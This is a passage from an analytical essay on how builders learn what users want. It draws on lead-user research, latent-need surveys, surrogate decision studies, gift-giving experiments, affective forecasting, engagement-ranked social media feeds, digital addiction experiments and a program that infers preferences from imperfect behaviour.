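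### Users who build their own

A builder can also look for people who have already made what they need, the lead users whom Keinonen discussed. Von Hippel (2005) writes in *Democratizing Innovation* that companies and individual consumers frequently develop or modify the products they use. The historians Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch, for example, have described how farmers adapted the Model T by jacking up its rear axle, running a belt from a wheel and using the engine to drive saws, washing machines and other equipment.

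To find such people, the builder starts from a need that seems to be growing and asks who has it worst. *Searching for Lead User Innovations*, a chapter of von Hippel's book, recommends *pyramiding*, or asking people with a strong interest in a subject to name someone who knows more about it. The traveller might send the carriage maker to her doctor, who drives at all hours in all weathers. The doctor might send him on to a mechanic who has fitted stiffer springs for the country roads. The mechanic can show the carriage maker a working solution as well as describe a need.

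The weakness is that lead users are unusual. The doctor can afford a mechanic and earns money on every trip, so what suits him may be useless to the traveller. Bruggeman and colleagues note that von Hippel himself warned against assuming that everyone else will want the same things as lead users.

The best-known test of the lead-user method took place at 3M. In a 2002 paper, Gary Lilien and colleagues compared five product ideas from the company's lead-user projects with 42 that the same divisions had developed in other ways. The lead-user ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million a year after five years, and the others had $18 million.

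These figures were forecasts, however, not actual sales. Five ideas is also a very small sample, and 3M had not assigned projects to the two methods at random. Teams that set out to find a major new product line will naturally forecast larger sales than teams improving an old one. Von Hippel co-wrote the study, as did Mary Sonnack, the 3M scientist who had helped turn the method into an industrial process. The study is good evidence that lead users gave 3M ideas its managers found exciting, but only later sales could show whether customers agreed.

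### Letting people try it

Each of these methods ends in a guess, so the builder eventually has to let people try something. In *probe and learn*, as business scholars call it, a company releases an early version as the first step of development rather than the last, and watches how people respond. Narver and colleagues say Motorola, General Electric and Corning have worked this way.

The best way to find a need that nobody can voice is to have people try a prototype, because they don't have to imagine anything. If a dealer lends the traveller a car for a month, she may find that she can't bear the noise but has visited her sister every Sunday. She could not have reported either on a questionnaire beforehand.

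But she is judging one car for one month. If it breaks down every week, she may decide against cars when she has reason to reject only this one, and the Sunday visits may stop when the novelty wears off. A working prototype is also expensive, so by the time a company has built one, it has usually settled on a direction and has reasons to ignore signs that it chose wrongly. Kamen had working Segways but let few members of the public near them. Builders may learn more from a rough model made early, while it is still easy to discard, than from a polished one.

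### Do firms that look for latent needs do better?

Narver and colleagues asked 120 senior managers in 41 business units, from 25 companies, how far various statements described their business. Some of the statements concerned a *responsive* approach, which aims at needs that customers express. (The 2000 paper calls this "reactive", and the version they published in 2004 calls it responsive.) Others concerned a *proactive* approach, which aims at latent needs. The managers also rated how well their business was doing. The correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, were as follows:

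| Managers' rating of | Responsive approach | Proactive approach |
|---|---|---|
| New-product success | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Sales growth | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Profitability | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Innovativeness | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The difference for new products is large, but the data can't support Narver's conclusion, reported by the University of Washington, that the more proactive a business is, the greater its new-product success will be. The businesses were not a random sample, as Narver and colleagues acknowledge, and a correlation at one moment can't show whether looking for latent needs makes a firm successful or whether success gives it the money to look. The same managers rated both their methods and their results, and those who were proud of one may well have rated both highly. The measure of new-product success was based on two questions whose answers agreed rather poorly. Some of the statements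 used to measure proactiveness described working with lead users or being willing to make one's own products obsolete, so the scale measures boldness as well as insight into customers.

Later research has complicated the result without removing these problems. Atuahene-Gima, Slater and Olson (2005), in *The Contingent Value of Responsive and Proactive Market Orientations*, found support for distinguishing the two approaches and concluded that firms need both, but at alternating levels. *A survey on the responsive and proactive market orientation (2005–2015)* describes research that mostly related the two approaches to business performance. Much of it again used questionnaires; *The impact of different types of market orientation on product innovation performance*, for example, surveyed 227 Chinese manufacturers. Schulze (2022), in *Completing the market orientation matrix*, notes that researchers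 have still studied proactive firms far less than responsive ones. An ethical argument depends on whether the firms read their customers correctly and left them better off, and managers' opinions of their firms' profits are poor evidence of either.

Another objection is that only large companies can afford to look for latent needs. Slater and Narver (1999), in *Market-oriented is more than being customer-led*, listed this among several criticisms they considered largely unfair extrapolations of their view. They have a point about the simpler methods, since the carriage maker's interview took him an hour.

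### Norman's objection

People who use these methods tend to think the faster-horse saying teaches the wrong lesson. *Faster* (2020), a software developer's blog post, quotes the developer's friend Tristan Seligmann, who says users will give bad answers to a question like "how can we improve your horse?" because they lack the skills to answer it. The remedy, he says, is "to ask better questions, not to ask no questions". The post also objects to engineers who think they are cleverer than their users and so have no need to consult them.

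Don Norman, a design writer who once worked at Apple, doubts that asking people any question would have led to the car. In *Technology First, Needs Last*, a 2010 column for the magazine *Interactions*, he concluded that studying people's needs is very good for improving existing products but "essentially useless" for breakthroughs. He said that design research and market research had played no part in inventions such as the airplane, the car, the telephone and text messaging, which inventors made because new technology had made them possible. Edison launched the phonograph for office use within months of inventing it, without questioning whether anyone needed it, and a competitor later saw that it was better suited to recorded music. On this account, people come to need a technology after it exists. Civilization managed for thousands of years without flush toilets, which many people now consider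 essential.

Norman's list shows that breakthroughs can happen without design research, but not that design research can't produce them. He chose the inventions because they succeeded, and several are older than the profession. To support the stronger claim, he would need to compare how often each approach succeeds, and he himself puts the failure rate of radical new products at 90 to 95 per cent. Steele (2020) reports a 40 per cent failure rate in *Latent customer needs can be discovered and knowable, says marketing expert*, but that figure covers new products of all kinds. The 3M study is evidence against Norman's claim, but its forecasts are too weak to refute it.

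He also uses "need" in a narrow sense. Nobody in 1890 needed a car the way a family miles from any shop needs one now, and he is right that this dependence developed after the technology. But people already had the purposes the car served, and by 1900 many were asking for one. Nobody would have invented the petrol engine by studying travellers, but such a study could have shown an engineer who had one that farmers cared about high wheels and a low price, which would have helped some manufacturers of the time.

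The marketing scholar Kevin Bao, whose research Steele describes, takes a middle position. He argues that companies can learn about needs their customers don't know they have, both from their own experience in the market and by watching collaborators and competitors. On that view, the technology may well come first, but the builder then learns what it is good for by paying attention to the people who use it, much as Ford did with his eight early models.

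Norman would probably not object, since he thinks research should begin once a company has chosen a direction. He expects technologists' first attempts to be "complex, overwhelming, and just plain horrid", which is a strong reason to study users soon afterwards. In an earlier essay, Norman told designers to leave unmet needs alone, but in an interview with Design Observer (2025) he said "we must do design research, but we also have to do things". Most builders never produce a breakthrough, so it hardly matters to a carriage maker that questioning a customer will not lead to the airplane.

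### A share in the decision

In all the methods so far, the builder studies the user and then decides what to make. Participatory designers think the user should help decide. Their movement began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers started working with trade unions whose members faced new computer systems chosen by their managers. They argued that workers know things about their jobs that no outsider will learn by watching, and that people have a right to a say in the systems that will govern their working day. The second argument would hold even if an observer could learn everything about a job.

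In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, who took part, later described how typographers acted out their work with mock-ups, including an empty cardboard box labelled as a desktop laser printer. Few of the typographers could have used such a printer before. This partly answers Norman, because it suggests that ordinary users can help shape a new technology before it reaches them, even if they don't invent it.

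Sharing in the decision also protects users in a way that an interview does not. The carriage maker can listen sympathetically to the traveller and still build whatever he had in mind, but if his plans need her agreement, she can stop him. Her agreement gives him the authority to build, and he no longer has to rely on his own theory of what she would value.

But participation takes a lot of people's time, and those who can spare it may not speak for the rest. It can also become a formality if managers consult a committee whose advice they are free to ignore. A carmaker can't involve every future buyer in its decisions, and buyers can refuse to buy the car. The case for sharing the decision is stronger when the users are few, the builder knows who they are, and they can't easily leave, as with the staff of a newspaper or the tenants of a building. Participation also has an obvious place for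 people who will never use the product, as few other methods do. If a county asked its residents to choose between a trolley line and a better road for cars, the vote would include a farmer whose crops would be covered in dust from the road, whom a builder would miss by interviewing only travellers.

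## How well do people judge what others want?

Designers who have watched and interviewed users still have to judge what those users want, and business research rarely checks whether they judge correctly. Doctors and psychologists have tested such judgements more directly. In a typical study, one person predicts what another would choose, the other answers separately, and the researchers compare the two. The people predicting are mostly relatives, doctors, friends and spouses. They mean well, and many know the other person far better than a builder knows a customer.

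### Relatives who decide for a patient

When patients can no longer make decisions and have not named anyone to make them, most US states tell doctors to turn to a close relative. This *surrogate* is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, even if the relative thinks a different one would be better. A daughter who has to say whether her unconscious father would want dialysis to keep him alive is therefore doing preference inference.

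Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed the research on how well surrogates predict what patients would want. According to their follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imaginary scenarios, nearly all about treatment to save or prolong life. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether the doctor should try to revive him if his heart stops. The patients said what they would want, and the surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

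Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their wishes no more accurately than the next of kin whom state law would have designated, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Several studies found that doctors predicted even less accurately than relatives.

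People may misjudge what others want partly because they assume others are like them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves.

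The main weakness of this research is that the patients were guessing too. Unconscious patients can't say what they want, so the studies ask people while they are awake what they would want in a coma, which they have never experienced, and compare their answers with their surrogates' predictions. The 68 per cent therefore measures how often surrogates match a stated preference. If a patient was wrong about what he would want, a surrogate who predicted the same wrong answer would count as accurate.

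### Predicting from other people's answers

In their 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could match the relatives. From surveys of the American public, they worked out that most people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. They then applied this rule to every patient, whoever it was. In the scenarios where they could make the comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the relatives 78.4 per cent. (Both figures are higher than 68 per cent probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar subjects such as comas.)

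So relatives with decades of acquaintance did no better, on average, than a rule based on what most Americans say they want. The comparison may favour the rule a little, because the researchers left out health states for which they had no survey data. Relatives and the rule can also score equally while making different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who wants what most people don't. It would be wrong, for example, about a man who would want every possible treatment even in a permanent coma, though his daughter may well know that about him.

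Researchers have since proposed more refined versions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler for a *patient preference predictor*. They would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment choices, and use the results to estimate what a similar patient would want. Brian Earp and colleagues more recently proposed training a language model on a patient's own digital traces, such as social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains that they were responding to the complaint that decisions about a patient should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income.

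Philosophers and doctors still disagree about both kinds of predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reviews the reasons on each side, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the personal version. To justify its extra complexity, a personal model would have to predict better than both the simple rule and the relatives, including for patients who differ from the majority, whom the rule fails. A model that can write in a patient's own style might persuade a family whether or not it is accurate.

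Even a perfect prediction of what someone would choose doesn't settle whether it is right to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that the surrogate should therefore decide the same way. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman will refuse an operation, and the surgeon cancels it while she is sitting in the waiting room. He has matched her preference but made a decision that was hers to make. Relying on a prediction is more defensible when the patient is unconscious and can't decide, but most builders have users who can decide for themselves.

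### Doctors who could have asked

Doctors often misjudge what patients want, even when the patients are awake and able to talk. In *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the English health charity The King's Fund, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue that doctors are bad at inferring what a patient would choose if fully informed, an inference they call a *preference diagnosis*. Their most striking figures come from a 2010 study of breast cancer. Doctors believed that 71 per cent of patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent did. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 per cent did.

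These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients reported. They don't show how often doctors misjudged individual patients. A doctor with a mistaken idea of the average patient could still ask each woman what matters to her, though one who believes the 71 per cent figure has less reason to. A woman may also care a good deal about keeping her breast without calling it a top priority.

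Mulley and colleagues tell the story of Susan to show how such a mistake can go unnoticed. Susan is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Her surgeon insists on a mastectomy, and the operation goes well. Then she meets a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy to slow the cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realizes that she would have chosen the same, but she tells no one, so her surgeon never learns that he misjudged what she wanted.

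Mulley and colleagues think businesses take more care because misunderstanding customers can bankrupt them. This gives businesses too much credit, since a customer who puts up with a bad product may say nothing, as Susan did.

### Gifts

Choosing a present is a more ordinary case of judging what someone else wants. In *Give them what they want*, Gino and Flynn (2011) reported five studies in which people appreciated requested gifts more than unrequested ones, while givers expected both to please equally. Jarrett (2011) describes the methods in *The psychology of gift giving*. Nearly 200 people recalled wedding gifts they had given or received, and 160 others imagined birthday gifts. In the third study, 90 people took part in a gift exchange using Amazon wish lists. Some givers chose an item from the recipient's list, while others saw the list but had to think of something else. Recipients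 preferred the listed items and found them more thoughtful and personal, which the givers did not expect.

Two further studies qualified this result. When the recipient asked for one particular thing instead of supplying a list, givers correctly expected it to please the recipient more than a surprise would. In a study of 107 students, recipients said they would appreciate money even more than the things they had requested, although givers expected the opposite. A wish list may be a better guide than a giver's guess and still leave out what the recipient would like best.

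It would be risky to rely on this paper alone, because its co-author Francesca Gino has been accused of fabricating data in at least four of her studies. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after the accusations, which she denies. She sued Harvard and lost on all eight claims in November 2026. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she has asked the judge to reconsider one of them. Journals have retracted four of her papers, and the researchers who blog as Joe Leif Uri (2026) have presented evidence of fraud in a fifth in *Data Falsificada #5*. The gift paper is not one of those five, but Many Co-Authors, a project that records who ran the studies in Gino's joint papers, lists her as having run all five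 gift studies.

Morgan Ward and Susan Broniarczyk found similar results in an experiment where people chose a lamp for a friend, either from the friend's gift registry or from elsewhere. IOL's *Why your BFF gets you terrible gifts* reports that recipients rated their satisfaction at 8.4 out of 10 for registry lamps and 6.6 for the others, and that the closest friends chose worst. According to the abstract of their paper, *Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive* (2016), close friends strayed from the registry when they would get credit for their choice, because they wanted the gift to show how close the friendship was.

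Gift givers may choose a different lamp partly because they want to show how well they know the recipient, rather than because they misjudge which lamp she would like. Some recipients may value that gesture too, and a satisfaction rating for the lamp could miss it. Builders have less excuse, since customers don't order lamps to find out how well the maker knows them. But builders also like to put their own mark on what they make, and may mistake that wish for insight into the user.

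Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015) summarize several related errors that gift givers make. Givers care more than recipients do about how desirable a gift is, and less about how practical it is. Givers also think that spending more money or thought will earn more appreciation, but recipients hardly seem to notice. In each case, givers put too much weight on something that matters more to them than to recipients. A lamp maker could easily overvalue a difficult piece of engraving in the same way.

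### Imagining and asking

People often try to understand someone by imagining themselves in that person's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments, which found no consistent evidence that this makes judgements more accurate. When the researchers described several tests of the approach to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that it would improve accuracy.

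In the first fifteen experiments, participants did tasks such as reading emotions from faces and telling real smiles from fake ones. The next nine were closer to a builder's task. In most of them, people predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of various activities, films, jokes, works of art or opinions, and some were told to imagine being the other person. Overall, these instructions did not improve accuracy on any of three measures and slightly reduced it on one. People were also far too confident about partners they knew well. In one experiment, participants given no such instructions thought they had predicted their partner's exact ratings for about 24 of 37 activities, but they got about 12 right.

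Eyal and colleagues suggest that imagining another person's perspective fails because it adds no information. It can make people rely less on their own opinions, but whatever they use instead may be no better. Couples often agree, so each partner's opinions are often a good guide to the other's. In an earlier study, spouses would have predicted better if they had assumed that their partner shared all their views.

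The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

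| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used whatever strategy seemed best | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking was almost bound to be more accurate than imagining, as Eyal and colleagues acknowledge, because the correct answer was whatever the partner reported a few minutes later. The more useful result is that people's confidence had no significant relationship to their accuracy. Those who had imagined their partner's day felt about as sure as those who had asked.

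Asking improved the couples' predictions only for the statements they had discussed. On the others, they did no better than people who hadn't asked anything. This probably helps explain why asking helped these couples when discussions with patients didn't help surrogates. A father who once told his daughter that he never wanted to be a burden hasn't told her whether to treat his pneumonia. However, the 20 statements were deliberately unrelated, and a user's needs are usually more closely related. Someone who learns that the traveller stays at home when the river road is muddy can infer something about the wheels she needs.

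### When people misjudge themselves

Asking people what they want works less well if they don't know how they will react to getting it. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call predicting one's own feelings *affective forecasting*, and their research suggests that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, assistant professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years. Former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were not much less happy than those who had received it. The study compared different people, so it can't show how wrong any one professor's forecast was. A 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed the same students over time. The students expected their randomly assigned dormitory to affect their happiness a lot, but a year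 later it had made very little difference.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the questions researchers ask. Someone may correctly predict how she will feel *about* losing a job, even if she later reports feeling fairly cheerful in general. Wilson and Gilbert disagreed, but even on their account, people mostly misjudge how much something will matter to them, not whether they will like it. A traveller who overestimates how much a faster horse will change her life may still be right to prefer it to her present one.

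Patients also misjudge treatments simply because they have the facts wrong. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, cites an American study of patients with stable heart disease having a procedure to widen a narrowed artery. Nearly 90 per cent believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. Better information can change what people ask for. In a British randomized trial, 48 per cent of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under ordinary care, compared with 38 per cent of those who received information about their options and were interviewed about what they wanted. In a Toronto trial, information reduced the share of heart patients who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent.

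Mulley earns royalties from such information materials, but the results come from other people's trials. Those results are good evidence that a request can differ from an informed preference. But they don't support replacing the request with the doctor's guess, because the patients still chose for themselves.

Someone who misjudges her own reactions may still judge them better than anyone else does. To find out who judges better, a study would have to compare her forecast and an outsider's with how she later felt. Most of the experiments on surrogates and couples can't do this, because they treat what the person says as the correct answer. The gift studies come closer, since they asked people how pleased they were with a particular present, and people were more pleased with things they had requested than with the givers' own ideas. On this evidence, a builder who can talk to a user should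 trust her account of what she wants over his own impression of her, while correcting any facts she has wrong. For a minor feature, asking may not be worth the trouble.

### Products nobody has tried

This evidence is weaker for products that are new to the user. People can only put things they have heard of on a wish list, and the couples were predicting opinions that their partners could report immediately. If a dealer in 1900 asks a traveller whether she would enjoy owning a car, she can only predict. But she can report how long the trip to town takes, what she spends on oats and when she last stayed at home because of the mud. So a builder who needs to know about her life should ask her, even if the product is unfamiliar to her.

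We can also infer little about skilled designers from the experiments. The spouses and friends had known the other person for years, but they had no special knowledge of the films or lamps, and most had made no systematic inquiry. A carriage maker who has interviewed twenty travellers and knows what an engine can do might predict their reactions to a car better than they could, but he would still have to test his predictions. His good intentions and confidence would be weak evidence that he was right, since the surrogates also meant well and the couples were also confident.

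When an experience is new to someone, another person who has had it may be a better guide. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted much more accurately, but most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

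Spending five minutes with a stranger matters much less than buying a car, and the women were students at the same university, who probably had similar tastes. Still, the traveller could learn more from her doctor, who has driven a car through a winter, than from a dealer who tries to imagine being her. The doctor can tell her how often the car broke down and whether he was cold, though she would have to allow for the fact that he has more money than she does.

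## Does behaviour show what people value?

A builder who doesn't trust his own guesses about users, or their predictions about themselves, can watch what they do. The economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of revealed preference in 1938. As long as a person's choices are consistent, an economist can use them to work out how she ranks the options without asking her.

Builders have good reasons to infer what people value from what they choose. People can say anything in an interview, but they give something up when they choose. Choices also leave records that builders can learn from. Ford had the sales of eight models over five years, and an online service can learn from millions of people in an afternoon. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023. Twitter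 predicted whether the user would respond to each post in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This kind of ranking treats a person's attention to a post as a sign that she wants to see it.

A choice can mislead, though, if the builder doesn't know what the person believed or what else she could have had. Someone who buys a carriage lamp without knowing that it blows out at a trot hasn't shown that she wants a lamp like that. A traveller who spent $400 on a horse and buggy in 1900 wasn't rejecting a good car at the same price, because nobody was selling one. A careful builder can allow for both problems, but it is harder to interpret the behaviour of people who know the facts and have alternatives, yet keep doing something they wish they did less.

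### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such people to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he would probably be right to refill it.

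They built a mathematical model of the same problem in a social media feed. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current post, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically scrolls to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the feed at all.

The model has four quantities. While the user is still interested, a post is worth *v* to her reflective self on average, and *W* is what she could have got from doing something else in that time. After each post, there is a chance *q* that she is still interested. The chance that a post hooks her impulsive self is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". On average she reads 1/(1 − *q*) posts before she has had enough, and gains *v* − *W* from each. She then reads another *p*/(1 −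 *p*) posts because she can't stop, and each of these costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So, on average:

Posts read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the feed at all.

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so she stays interested for ten posts on average. The company then makes its posts more and more moreish without making them any better:

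| Chance that a post hooks her (*p*) | Posts read | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that counts only the posts she reads will see a rise from 10 to 13 and may think it is pleasing her, although she has lost more than half the benefit. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, she will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the level that keeps people reading longest always leaves them with no net benefit. In this example, she would read 15 posts at that level.

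The company could also have reached 13 posts by holding her interest for longer. With no moreishness and a *q* of about 0.92, she would read 13 posts and gain 6.5. The average number of posts read is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it which change it has made. Moreishness isn't always bad, either. If more gripping posts were also better, so that *v* rose from 1.5 to 1.7 as *p* rose from 0 to 0.5, her net benefit would rise from 5 to 6.

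The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It wrongly assumes that people who stay longer are happier, and a company paid by advertisers has less reason to notice this mistake. But the table shows a loss only because Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, as they openly say. If the impulsive self's pleasure counted too, some of the loss would disappear.

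### What users say about what they are shown

To test whether something like this happens on a real service, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see posts like each one.

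Users rated the engagement-ranked posts very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political posts in that feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. The political posts that the ranking picked were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so the extra time brought users little more of what they said they wanted, and less of it in politics. Critics of social media often make a stronger charge than these results support, since users didn't like the ranked feed less as a whole. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

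Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the same posts, using the ten each person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. With only about twenty posts to choose from, there may not have been many civil ones from opponents. Still, a feed can match what its reader says she wants and be no better for the people attacked in it.

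Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried acting on what people would like to want. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. From the answers, they trained programs to predict both preferences in new people. In the main experiment, 6,488 participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and most then received a recommendation for one of the other ten based on either their predicted actual preference or their predicted ideal one. (A control group got an article at random.) The ideal version was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the actual version a celebrity-style paternity scandal. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two versions would have recommended different articles.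 Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal version also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service. A company that judged the two versions by clicks would have picked the one people valued less by most other measures.

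The paper's title claims more than this. Participants *felt* better off after one article, and some may have given the answer they thought a sensible person would give about personal finance. They also enjoyed the ideal articles less, which should be given some weight. Someone who reads about a paternity scandal after a hard day at work may be getting what she needs. Both kinds of preference came from what people said, so the experiment doesn't directly compare words with behaviour.

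### People who pay to be stopped

Much of the evidence in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) is behaviour, so it better answers sceptics who think people's clicks are honest and their survey answers are not. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Having the limits available cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants would also give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have no reason to do if they were already spending their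 time as they wished.

In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use, and they cut 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after. This suggests that app use is partly a habit, with use today making use tomorrow more likely. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than 22 minutes because, in the model, each day's lapse strengthens the habit.

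Participants varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they used their phones. The brief puts the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year for all American users, but cites estimates that a single platform benefits Americans by between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. So a person can use a service more than she would like and still be much better off than without it.

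The 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about demand and habits, while the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment. Even the 22 minutes may be too high for ordinary life, because the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The participants were also volunteers, the experiment began early in the pandemic, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

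People set one-hour limits on scrolling and also scroll for two hours, and these behaviours give conflicting evidence of what they value. Allcott and colleagues treat the limit as the better guide, because they define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen for oneself in advance. The definition is sensible, but they assumed it rather than deriving it from their data. Someone else might argue that a woman who sets her limits on Sunday has forgotten how tired she will be by Thursday, and that her choice on Thursday is the better guide.

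### The vegetarian café and the doughnut shop

Builders can use behaviour as evidence of what people value, while allowing for the mistakes people tend to make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a computer program that infers preferences in this way, and tested it on imaginary people looking for somewhere to eat.

One of them, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Evans and colleagues explain this with *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards. For example, someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In a simple version, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the delay.

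Suppose Alice values the café's lunch at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the minutes until she can have it. When she sets out, the café is twelve minutes away and the doughnut shop ten. Lunch is then worth 10/13, or 0.77, and the doughnut 6/11, or 0.55, so she heads for the café. Ten minutes later she is outside the doughnut shop, where the doughnut is worth 6 and lunch, still two minutes away, is worth 10/3, or 3.3. Her route helps to show that she wanted lunch at the start, because if she had set out for a doughnut, she would have gone to an identical shop only nine minutes from where she began. Her friend Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her own weakness, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

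The program calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses explains what a person did. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop on two outings and at the café on one, yet the program put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that she prefers doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as a random error.

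A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, which seems about right for three meals. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's. The participants too favoured explanations in which the traveller gave in to temptation or avoided it, although they had already seen two trips that suggested the traveller liked the café. False beliefs allow other explanations. If there is also a noodle shop, and it is closed, Beth may have gone the long way round because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

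### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

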